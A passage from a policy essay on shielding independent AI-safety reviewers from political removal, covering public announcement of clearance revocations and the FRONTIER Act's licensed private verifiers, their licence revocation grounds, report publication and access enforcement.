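A review body could announce each removal within a day or two, giving the date and the agency's stated reason. This would not restore anyone's access, but it would help readers judge whether officials were using their power against critics. For example, readers might suspect retaliation if an agency removed a reviewer for "no longer needing access" four days after she filed a critical report and two weeks before testing ended. Officials who expected that suspicion might hesitate to remove a critic.

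The announcement could harm the reviewer. She may not want her colleagues to know that she lost her clearance over debts or drinking, and a foreign intelligence service might take an interest in someone who has recently seen secrets and has a grievance. The body could let her decide whether to be named, and describe the reason for the revocation only by its heading in the adjudicative guidelines.

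Officials could get round the rule by giving an empty reason, such as the "national interest", or by never inviting the critic. Some might welcome the publicity. The Trump administration itself announced most of its revocations of critics' clearances, and another official list of removed experts could frighten those who remain. Publication is therefore more useful against quiet removals, including decisions that a reviewer no longer has a "need to know", than against a president who wants removals to be noticed.

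### Private verifiers with a legal right of access

Congress could also move routine review from the executive's own staff to licensed private companies called independent verification organisations. Sexton thinks this could insulate decisions from White House interference, but sees two drawbacks. The developers pay the verifiers, who might approve systems without proper scrutiny, and private companies would have a harder time getting classified information than a government agency would.

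The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set up such a system. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes to the finished report before officials saw it.

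#### How a verifier could lose its licence

The bill's provisions on verifiers do not require verifiers' staff to hold clearances, so a revocation would not stop ordinary reviews. A verifier would depend on its licence instead. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that a new under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary would license and oversee the verifiers. Officials could still exclude verifiers through licensing.

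The under secretary would have to revoke a licence after certain findings, for example that the verifier had submitted a misleading plan, lost its independence from the AI industry or used obsolete methods. Panels of experts would advise on these decisions. These grounds are narrower than the "national interest", and a verifier could probably ask a court to check the evidence, because the Egan rule covers clearances and not business licences. But the list of grounds is not exhaustive, and an official who disliked a verifier's conclusions could find something obsolete in most testing methods. The rules also require independence only from industry, not from the government.

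Losing a licence would do more damage than losing a clearance, because it would stop everyone at the company from doing these assessments. The harm would be smaller if several other verifiers existed. Congress's audit office would report every year on how many verifiers there were and what kept others out of the market. A verifier could also subcontract part of an assessment to specialists, including, in principle, a firm with cleared staff.

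Developers would have to publish the reports. They could remove passages to protect, for example, trade secrets or national security, but would have to describe what kind of material they removed and why. The verifier would have to state in its report any significant limit on its access. Readers could then see that a gap existed, though not what was in it.

#### Enforcing the right of access

Verifiers would have a right to see the developer's unredacted records and systems and to speak to its staff. A developer that refused could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's remedy for a refusal is a report to Congress, but the FRONTIER Act would let the US attorney general, or any state attorney general who had joined the scheme, go to court. A state could therefore try to enforce a verifier's access even if the federal government did not want to.

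The federal government could still delay such a case. If the US attorney general sued over the same violations after a state had done so, the state's case would have to wait. Officials who wanted to protect a favoured developer could therefore file a suit and pursue it half-heartedly. The bill also would not help a reviewer whom the NSA had excluded from its classified benchmark, because the right of access applies only to developers.
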